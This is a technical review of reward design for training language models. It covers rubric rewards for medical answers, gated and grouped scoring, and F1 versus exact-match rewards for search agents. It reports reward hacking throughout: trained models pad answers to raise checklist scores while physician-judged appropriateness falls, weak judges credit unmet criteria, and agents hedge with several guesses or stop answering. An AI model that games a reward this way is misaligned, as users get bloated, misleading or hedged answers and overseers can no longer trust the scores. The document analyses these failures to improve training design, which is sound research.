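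Noise does matter for instruction following in general. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on constraints that a program can check did better than models trained on a mix of these and constraints that need judgment. They attribute this mainly to the precision of the reward. This is a reason to use accurate verifiers, which would help both graded and all-or-nothing rewards.

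### The metric favors one reward

He and colleagues note that their all-or-nothing reward matches how instruction-following benchmarks are scored. This match is also the main limit on their result. *AdvancedIF* counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets every criterion, so one of the three models was trained on almost exactly what the test measures. Liquid AI's *ifbench latest* explains that IFBench also passes a prompt only when the response meets every constraint.

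All-or-nothing and graded scoring can rank two models differently. Suppose every rubric has seven criteria. One model meets all seven on 58% of prompts and four on the rest. The other meets all seven on 54% and six on the rest. The first model ranks higher under all-or-nothing scoring, but the second ranks higher under graded scoring because it meets more criteria on average.

| Metric | First model | Second model |
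|---|---|---|
| Prompts with every criterion met | 58% | 54% |
| Share of all criteria met | 82% | 93% |

Training on the fraction of criteria met might produce the second model, but the published scores would show only its lower rate of complete success, because He et al. do not report the share of criteria that each of their models met.

In one of their examples, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, listed in order of length, each with a header in bold, italics and underline. The response meets six of the seven criteria, but its headers are only bold, so it earns 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.86 under the fraction reward. Most people planning a hike would put its value closer to 0.86, but someone who feeds the response into a program that looks for those headers might agree with the 0.

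### Averaging to avoid sparse rewards

Many developers still average over constraints, because a model rarely satisfies all of them when there are many. If a model has an independent 40% chance of satisfying each of five constraints, it satisfies all five about 1% of the time.

Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, designed their training around this problem. The reward averages one score per constraint. A program scores constraints such as a required format as 0 or 1, and for constraints such as imitating an author's style, a small trained model estimates the probability that the response complies. They also made five versions of each instruction with five constraints, with the first constraint alone, the first two, and so on up to all five.

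They trained several models this way. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, and other models gained between 7 and 17 points. IFEval gives credit for a prompt only if the response follows every instruction in it, so the averaged reward also raised the rate of complete success. On another benchmark, CFBench, the share of constraints that the 7-billion-parameter model satisfied rose from 72% to 77%, and the share of prompts with every constraint satisfied rose from 36% to 42%.

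These gains show that a model trained on averaged rewards need not get stuck on its easy constraints. Ren and colleagues never trained a model with a binary reward for the whole response, so their results don't show that averaging beats all-or-nothing scoring. Their closest comparison still averaged over the constraints but replaced each constraint's estimated probability with 0 or 1, which lowered the IFEval score to 69.9%. Leaving out the shorter versions of the instructions had a larger effect, lowering the score to 67.7%.

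The shorter versions may also protect against the stall the Princeton group found. When an instruction has only one constraint, the model can't settle for a half-right response. The training set mixed 48 types of constraint, so a type that appears with an easier one in one prompt can appear alone in another. In the Princeton experiment, every prompt had the same two constraints, so the model never practised the alphabet rule by itself.

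Averaging remains common in rubric training too. Surge AI, which supplied the prompts for *AdvancedIF*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and planning tasks with the fraction of criteria satisfied as its reward. Scale Labs also used a graded rubric reward but adjusted the weights during training, giving more weight to criteria that some of the model's current responses met and others missed, so an easy criterion that every response meets has little influence. The method beat fixed weights in 24 of 30 comparisons, raising both the average rubric score and the share of prompts with every required criterion met, and it reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The baseline was also a graded reward, so the result supports adjusting the weights but doesn't show whether a binary reward would have done as well.

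## Medical checklists: higher scores, worse answers

In medical advice, one item, such as telling a patient to go to the hospital now, can matter more than everything else in the answer, whereas a response that follows six of seven formatting instructions usually gives the user most of what they wanted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained with partial credit on medical checklists. Its checklist score rose, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell by more than half.

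### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric reward works like the weighted reward for unit tests, except that a language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Some rubrics also give negative weights to things a response should avoid. These reduce the weight earned but don't count toward the total, and designers limit the result to between 0 and 1.

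Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this explicit aggregation. They had a language model use reference answers to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In training, these labels had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents), but the reference answer is about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (apply the formula, state the dose of about 150 mEq), three important ones (explain why to give only part, show the calculation, use the patient's data), an optional one about interpreting the test results, and a pitfall about the risk of overcorrection. The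 weights add up to 5.3.

The question asked only for the dose, but an answer that meets every criterion except stating the dose earns 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. A short answer that gives the right dose and says that faster correction is risky earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5.3 = 0.49.

With implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the response a single score from 1 to 10. The designer no longer fixes what each criterion is worth, so the judge can mark an answer down heavily for one serious omission. Implicit aggregation gave the best overall results in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, it beat a judge's score without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms.

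### Coverage up, appropriateness down

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and the weighted sum on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. Rubric coverage is the model's score on the criteria specific to each conversation, the number published work usually reports. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on for judging whether the response gets the decision right for this user. The paper kept this second set out of training.

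Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It fell in all three training runs, and it also fell in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the experiment with regular checkpoints, appropriateness dropped by about 20 points in the first 50 of 300 steps. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, roughly 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria for this case. The first requires the response to recommend care with enough urgency, without alarming the parent or burying the referral in text. The second requires it to ask for the facts needed to tell whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

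The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench verdicts was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. That makes it a reasonable stand-in for a physician, but physicians often disagree about these criteria. Two judges also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94% of the time.

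### Length, judge, data and drift

The researchers tested several explanations other than the weighted sum. They first halved the limit on response length, which made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness at 27.1. The answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't show what would happen with very short answers. A model trained with implicit aggregation is more informative, because its answers were almost as long as those of the model trained on the sum (10,700 characters), yet its appropriateness was 36.7.

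The effect also remained when the evaluating judge changed. GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge still fell, though by a smaller 8.2 points. But every reinforcement learning run with a rubric reward used the same training judge, so these checks don't show whether a better one would have prevented the damage.

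To test the data, they trained the model to imitate example answers from the same rubric collection, without reinforcement learning. Its appropriateness score rose to 66.3. The collection's makers had picked each example from six samples by rubric score, so light selection by checklist did no visible harm. The harm appeared when reinforcement learning optimized the score for hundreds of steps.

They also tried a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behavior. Small penalties lowered coverage and left appropriateness between 25.8 and 27.9. A large one brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but it did so by preventing most of the learning, and coverage was only 1.8 points above the untrained model's.

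Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized unneeded tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3. If all criteria started with equal weights, the changes would still leave about 60% of the positive weight on criteria that aren't critical.

### A fixed price for every criterion

The weighted sum creates the same incentive as the graded reward for two instructions. Raising the chance of meeting a criterion by one percentage point raises the expected score in proportion to the criterion's weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. With 30 equally weighted criteria, a correct decision about emergency care and a reminder to drink water are each worth 3.3 points out of 100. A small model can learn to add the reminder every time, but may lack the clinical reasoning to make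 the decision reliably.

Checklists can contain criteria that are very easy to meet. One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing concrete warning signs that call for urgent care has a weight of 10, while repeating the user's statement that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8.

The researchers tested this incentive without training a model. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made the kinds of changes that trained models make, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

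| Edit to the answer | Change in reward under the sum |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Rewording alone can change a score by about one point, so changes of that size are noise. Deleting the key advice therefore barely lowers the score, while merely mentioning a relevant item raises it by much more. If the two effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one such mention scores 6.4 points higher. Adding relevant material that nobody asked for raises the score even more, by 22.7 points.

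The test can reveal a problem, but it doesn't predict well how much damage training will do. The researchers ran it in four domains and compared the results with the change in appropriateness after training on the sum, using the same general criteria in each.

| Domain | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
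| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medical checklists reward padding most, and measured answer quality fell furthest in medicine. But science checklists reward it least, and quality there still fell more than in dialogue, while writing improved. The researchers leave the reasons open, though they suggest that in science the model had to add real content to earn credit, which made its answers more complete and less focused. Whether such answers are worse is debatable, since in blind comparisons DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose the trained science model's answers and GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's.

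### Groups that count only as a whole

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for and changes how they turn into a score. A language model prepares each rubric once, before training:

1. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a good consultation.
2. It rewrites each group as one description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It ends the description with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.
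4. Each group gets the total weight of its criteria.

For the car accident, the 32 criteria become four groups: recognizing the emergency, listing possible causes, describing the expected tests, and communicating clearly. The judge gives one verdict per group. The emergency group holds about a quarter of the weight, and an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent loses that entire quarter.

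Grouping makes a criterion's pay depend on the rest of its group, as all-or-nothing scoring did for the two instructions. Suppose that a group has n criteria and holds W_k of the total weight W, and that the model meets the criteria independently with probabilities p_1 to p_n. The group's average contribution to the reward is

(W_k / W) × p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

The gain from raising p_i is the derivative of this with respect to p_i:

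(W_k / W) × (the product of the other probabilities in the group)

This equals the group's average contribution divided by p_i, so the criterion that the model meets least often pays the most.

In an example with 30 equal criteria in five groups of six, the model meets each of one group's five easy criteria 95% of the time and its decisive criterion 20% of the time. Meeting the decisive criterion one percentage point more often adds 0.2 × 0.95⁵ = 0.155 percentage points to the reward, compared with 0.033 under the sum. Meeting an easy criterion one percentage point more often adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95⁴ = 0.033, about the same as under the sum.

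The incentive weakens when the model fails most of a group. If it meets each of the other five criteria half the time, one more percentage point on any criterion adds only 0.006. This may be why deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric in the edit test, since an answer that already fails the group loses no more points there. The effects of the other edits changed more. Naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and recommending an unneeded test lowered it by 5.8.

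*MetaRubric* (2026) proposes a method that, like the Scale Labs method described earlier, keeps the sum and gives more weight during training to what the model gets wrong. It raises the weights for the kinds of criteria that the current model often fails.

The table gives the medical results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs per reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
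|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped but not rewritten | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

ProRubric beats the weighted sum by 10.8 points on appropriateness and 2.9 on coverage. Scoring each group on four grades instead of all-or-nothing worked about as well, and so did implicit aggregation, which has no groups, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to explain the gain. In all three rewards, the judge never scores each criterion separately for a formula to add up.

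ProRubric is still 17.3 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this to still summing scores across groups, which lets a response make up for failures in one group with credit from another. But the version with a single group has no such sum and still scores 36.9, which doesn't support their explanation. Its training signal was weaker, since about two thirds of its rollout groups received identical rewards, but a weaker signal should have kept it closer to the untrained model, so something else must account for most of the remaining gap.

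Length may be part of it, since ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. Adding a moderate KL penalty to ProRubric cut them to 4,900 and gave an appropriateness of 48.0 and a coverage of 30.5, a much better trade-off than either change gave alone. The sum with the same penalty reached only 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

The model that imitated example answers did better still on medical questions, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and HealthBench coverage level with ProRubric's. But it lost 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark and, in the 8-billion-parameter version, 12 points on a science one. ProRubric's advantage is therefore over other reinforcement learning rewards and in its average across domains. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the sum on literature questions, where users want a long list of everything relevant.

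### Making essential criteria a condition

A designer can also choose the most important criteria and withhold credit for the rest until the response meets them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at Huawei for models that answer questions about images, in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. Their rubrics label each criterion essential or additional and score it between 0 and 1. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria are only partly met. Otherwise it is the weighted sum of all the criterion scores.

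On the bicarbonate question, this rule gives zero instead of 0.81 to the answer that never states the dose. But it also gives zero to the short, correct answer, because the rubric marks the formula as essential too. If only the dose were essential, the short answer would keep its 0.49. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on which criteria are labelled essential. Once a response meets all of those, each further criterion again adds a fixed amount to the score, so padding raises the score as much as before.

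Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. The gated rubric reward gave 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. A reward for the final answer alone gave 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because the rubric reward also added credit for intermediate steps and used programs to check many of the criteria. The comparison also has no version that uses the same rubrics with a plain sum instead of the gate.

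Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, did compare gating with a sum, and the gate lost. They trained two models on medical, writing and legal rubrics after marking which criteria depend on others. For instance, credit for using evidence makes sense only if the facts are right. Strict gating removes the dependent credit whenever the judge finds the prerequisite unmet. Their own method reduces it in proportion to the judge's doubt:

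credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here p is the judge's score for the dependent criterion, q is the probability that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit the criterion keeps if it doesn't. For a strong prerequisite, λ is 0.2, so the criterion keeps 92% of its credit if q is 0.9 and 28% if q is 0.1.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B, average score | Llama-3.1-8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
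| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Gradual discount | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Lv and colleagues attribute the failure of strict gating to errors in the judge's verdicts. Such errors also make all-or-nothing scoring reject complete responses. If the judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong, a perfect response fails a gate of three essential criteria 27% of the time.

These scores come from benchmarks that use rubrics, so they could miss the kind of damage that showed up on the held-out physician criteria. In blind comparisons with a clear winner, people preferred the answers of the model trained on the discounted reward to those of the model trained on the sum 73% of the time. That supports the discount over the sum, but it doesn't show whether either model gave better answers than before training.

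### Weak judges and missing criteria

In an earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal but explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Scale AI on medical and science rubrics, scoring its answers with a weighted sum. Some runs used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models checked the judges' verdicts. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel 83% of the time and the strong one 92%.

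Exploitation was measured every 25 training steps as the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge's reward kept rising, but the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell.

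The judges made three main kinds of error, in roughly equal numbers. They passed a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them, treated something implied as if the response had stated it, or accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion asked for. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were almost the same.

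Even an accurate judge can distort the sum if it gives graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between the scores for meeting and missing a criterion can vary by criterion. If a judge gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, then meeting the first adds four times as much reward when the two have equal weight.

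Mahmoud and colleagues still had this problem when they used a strong judge. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts, and found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The researchers suspect this comes from what the rubrics leave out. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that require something to be present carried 90% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 9%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. The model's answers nearly tripled in length. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can be bloated, misleading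 or false. The researchers note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational and that they trained each version only once.

### Telling the explanations apart

Both accounts report that in medicine, answers get longer and mention more of the checklist items, and that judges who see no rubric tend to prefer the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues would improve the judge and add criteria for what to avoid, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* recommends changing how the reward combines the criteria.

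One experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of a missing criterion. The researchers added the same item to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table gives the resulting appropriateness scores; the untrained model scored 54.1.

| Reward | Original rubric | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
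| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding one criterion to the plain sum recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost, switching to ProRubric without it recovered 10.8, and doing both recovered 17.1. Each change helped even with the other in place, so both explanations seem partly right. The added criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some of its gain comes from training on the test. For that reason, the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric.

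The quality of the training judge could explain some of the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the strong judge cut the decline in overall quality, on a seven-point scale, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The results in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also suggest that the judge may have mattered. The share of physician criteria that a judge from the training judge's family passed but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed was 28% for the untrained model and about 45% for the model trained on the sum.

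Grouping criteria could also make a weak judge's errors matter more. A group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it, but the most common error in the Scale AI study was accepting a criterion that required two things when the response met only one. A weak judge might therefore give a response the whole group's weight for meeting part of it.

Separating these causes would require training models with each combination of a weak or strong judge, a plain sum or grouped scoring, and a rubric with or without criteria for errors and padding. Clinicians who hadn't seen the rubrics would then compare the answers. If the judge is the main cause, the plain sum should do little harm under a strong judge. If missing criteria are the main cause, adding them should fix the problems with the plain sum under either judge. If the sum itself is at fault, grouping should help under both judges,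 even when the rubric already penalizes errors and padding.

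## Search agents that give several answers to be safe

A model trained on medical checklists can raise its score by adding relevant material that nobody asked for. A question with a short factual answer leaves less room for that, but an unsure model can still hedge by giving several possible answers. Researchers have seen this problem mostly in search agents, models that answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. Whether hedging raises the score depends on how the verifier compares the answer with the reference.

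### Three ways to compare an answer with a reference

Verifiers usually normalize both texts first, for instance by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation. They then apply one of three rules:

- Exact match gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference, and 0 otherwise.
- Containment gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

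F1 combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. It is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If a question has several accepted references, the verifier takes the best score. Suppose the question is who won the 1994 World Cup and the reference is "Brazil".

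| Answer | Exact match | Containment | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brazil won it | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Brazil and Italy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Brazil, Italy | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Not Brazil | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Containment gives the same score to a right answer, a list that includes it, and even a denial of it. Exact match rejects the list, but it also rejects the correct answer "Brazil won it" when the reference is "Brazil". F1 gives "Brazil won it" and "Brazil and Italy" the same score.

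### When a list pays

Suppose the agent has three one-word candidates, with a 40%, 30% and 20% chance of being right. The table gives the average reward for an answer that lists one, two or all three of them, separated by commas. The last column uses a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall.

| Answer | Containment | Exact match | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
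| Top two | 0.70 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Containment scoring gives credit if the correct answer appears anywhere in the response, so each extra candidate improves the agent's chances. Exact match gives no credit for a list, even one that includes the correct answer. F1 penalizes long lists, but an unsure agent can still expect a higher score from giving two candidates than one.

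A list of n one-word candidates that includes the right one has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). If the chances of the candidates add up to S, the average is 2S/(n + 1). Adding another candidate with probability p changes this to 2(S + p)/(n + 2), which is higher if

p > S/(n + 1)

The right-hand side is half the average score before the addition, so a second candidate is worth adding if it is more than half as likely as the first. Here 0.30 is more than half of 0.40, so the second candidate is worth adding. The third has a probability of 0.20, which is below the 0.23 it would need.

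The weighted version is

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where a β below 1 favors precision. The same steps show that another candidate pays if its probability is above the current average score divided by 1 + β². For β = 0.5, the second candidate must be more than 80% as likely as the first, which means 0.32 here, so a single answer wins. It wins narrowly, since a second candidate at 33% would pay again. The incentive disappears completely only when β is 0 and recall counts for nothing.

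Small differences in wording also affect the reward. "Brazil and Italy" has three words, so a pair joined by "and" averages 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, less than the best single answer. The same pair with a comma averages 0.47. If a model sometimes leaves out the "and", those answers would get a higher reward, and training would reinforce leaving it out.

F1 also rewards vagueness when the possible answers share words. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 against a reference of "2 June 1943", because two of the three words match. An agent that knows only the month and year can answer "June 1943" and always score 0.8. Guessing the day gives a higher average score only if the guess is right more than 40% of the time.

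### What "exact match" meant

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search by having another model simulate the search engine. In early experiments with exact match as the reward, the trained model hedged by writing very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one. The team therefore switched the reward to F1.

This account doesn't fit the usual definition of exact match, under which a long answer that includes the reference earns zero. It also conflicts with the paper's own definition for evaluation, which counts a prediction as correct only if its normalized form equals a normalized reference. A containment check would reward long answers that include the reference. The early experiments may have used one and called it exact match, or the answers may have grown long for some other reason. Either way, the report is poor evidence against a reward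 based on strict equality.

Other work on search agents defines exact match as equality. Search-R1, a 2025 system that many later ones build on, rewards only an exact match with the reference. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), which follows it, gives 1 only if the answer is identical to the reference and adds 0.2 for the correct format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) also reward equality and report containment separately as a more lenient measure.

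Studies that trained on strict equality found the opposite of the *ZEROSEARCH* observation. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared answer lengths over the first 250 training steps. The average length, presumably in words or tokens, was 2.85 under F1 and 2.42 under exact match, and 90% of answers were no longer than 4 under F1 and 3 under exact match. F1 training therefore made answers slightly longer, as the arithmetic above suggests, but did not produce the long lists that containment scoring rewards.

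Another check uses the measurements by Jayadas and colleagues. Every exact match also passes the containment test, so subtracting the exact-match score from the containment score gives the share of answers that include the reference along with something else.

| Reward in training | Containment | Exact match | Reference plus extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.4% |
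| Exact match | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9% |
| F1 | 37.0% | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| F1 with a floor for format | 35.3% | 30.7% | 4.6% |

The model trained on F1 gave answers containing the reference plus extra text more than twice as often as the one trained on exact match. The extra text could be a second candidate or a harmless phrase such as "won it", and the totals count both together. Training also made the model more concise under every reward. Among answers that contained the reference, 37% of the untrained model's had extra text, compared with 18% of the F1 model's.

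### Which reward trained better agents

Requiring an exact match removes the incentive to list several answers, but also the partial credit that might help a weak model learn. The two studies that compared the rewards most directly reached different conclusions about which effect matters more.

Xu, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two sets of questions. They used PPO, an older method that scores each answer against a second network's forecast of the reward instead of against the answer's group. They tried three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a penalty of 0.1 for never searching and another 0.1 for giving no answer.

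Jayadas and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, using GRPO with groups of five. They used MuSiQue, a set of hard questions that each require linking two to four facts. Their third reward was F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a correctly formatted answer that shared no words with the reference. They ran training three times for each reward, with different random seeds.

Both teams tested on the same seven benchmarks. The table gives the average exact-match score as a percentage. The last column is F1 with the penalties in the first two rows and F1 with the floor in the third.

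| Model | Exact match | F1 | F1 with an extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7 | 28.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 27.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 |

Plain F1 scored lower than exact match in the larger models and higher in the smallest. The gap for the 3-billion-parameter model is under a point, and that study's table has no error bars. In the smallest model, exact match came last with all three seeds after 180 training steps, which would happen by chance one time in 27. But when training continued for two of the seeds, exact match overtook F1 with the floor in one of them. The researchers also picked each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the scores, perhaps unevenly.

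The most likely reason for the small model's poor results under exact match is that a group gives no training signal when all five of its answers fail. Early in training, about 4.5% of the model's answers were exactly right. At that rate, if every question were equally hard, all five answers would fail in 79% of groups. Even at the training peak of about 20%, a third of groups would give no signal. Jayadas and colleagues propose this explanation but did not record how often such groups occurred. They note that larger groups might have fixed the problem without partial credit.

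On the four benchmarks that need several linked facts, the small model trained on exact match ended 22.8% of its attempts without an answer, compared with 12.7% under F1 and 5.0% under F1 with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the model trained on exact match was right slightly more often than the others. Partial credit therefore helped here mainly by getting the agent to produce an answer at all.

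PPO doesn't need differences within a group, which may be why exact match held up better in the larger models. Those models also trained on easier questions, so exact matches were probably more common from the start. No one has tested either explanation directly. Jayadas and colleagues point out that model size alone can't explain the difference, because an earlier system, R1-Searcher, did better with F1 than with exact match at 7 billion parameters, in a side experiment with one seed.

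The results with the floor also show why training reward is a bad guide to accuracy. With one seed, F1 with the floor had the highest average reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches in training, 20.5%. A wrong answer in the right format still earned 0.1. The floor slightly reduces the incentive to hedge but doesn't remove it: with the candidates above, one answer averages 0.46 and two average 0.50.

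### Agents that stopped answering

The poor result for plain F1 in the larger models came from runs that collapsed. Xu, Lu and colleagues found that when the score dropped sharply, the agent answered a smaller share of the questions, but its accuracy on those it did answer stayed about the same. The agent had learned to withhold answers. The researchers think the model drifts toward this because a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, and withholding is easier.

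That is true of exact match as well, so it can't explain why F1 did worse. If anything, F1 gives an agent more reason to answer, because a wrong answer often earns partial credit for sharing a word with the correct one. Under either reward, any answer with some chance of being right earns more on average than no answer. An agent that stops answering is therefore not exploiting the reward, and the cause is more likely instability in training.

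Answer avoidance can also occur with rewards other than F1. Another experiment in the same paper used exact match as the reward and a prompt that required written reasoning before each step. That training also collapsed, and an example from its late stage shows the agent refusing to answer a question it could have handled.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, stabilized training without changing the reward. Their reward was the F1 score, given only if the format was correct, as is common for search agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, standard GRPO collapsed at step 58 of 205, and the model produced first garbled text and then repetition. They noticed that negative advantages outweighed positive ones through almost the whole run, so training kept pushing the model away from fluent but wrong attempts with little to pull it back. They scaled up the positive advantages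 on the final answer to balance the negative ones. They also reduced the penalty for search steps that had found useful documents in attempts that later failed. With these changes the run did not collapse, and average F1 on the seven benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 56.7.

The penalties in the study by Xu, Lu and colleagues and the floor in the study by Jayadas and colleagues work in much the same way, since both make a wrong answer score 0.1 more than no answer. The penalties added 3.8 points to the exact-match score of the 7-billion-parameter model, whose training had been collapsing, while the floor added 0.2 points for the small model, whose training had not been collapsing. Wan and colleagues also found that a small reward for a wrong answer in the right format made almost no difference. Such a term seems to help only if the agent is prone to stop answering. Xu, Lu and colleagues never combined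 the penalties with an exact-match reward, so their best result doesn't show that F1 is the better reward.

### Questions whose answer is a list

Some questions ask for several items, so a verifier can't simply reject lists. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, give agents 900 research tasks in 17 fields. One asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. The verifier, a language model, compares the agent's items with a reference set. Precision is then the share of listed items that are correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the agent listed. If the agent lists n items, h of them correct, and the reference has m,

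F1 = 2h / (n + m)

Adding an item with probability p of being correct raises the average score if p is above h/(n + m), which is half the current F1. The same rule applies to one-word candidates.

Suppose the reference has ten items and the agent is certain of six. Its F1 is 12/16 = 0.75, so adding any item more than 37.5% likely to be right raises its average score. Adding four items at 40% each raises the score to 0.76 but gives the user 2.4 errors on average instead of none. The threshold falls with the score, so an agent with an F1 of 0.2 gains by adding items that are only 11% likely to be right. F1 therefore gives the weakest agents the most reason to pad their lists. Gupta and colleagues write that the metric strictly penalizes agents that output many guesses, which is true of very unlikely guesses but not of items slightly less than 50% likely to be right.

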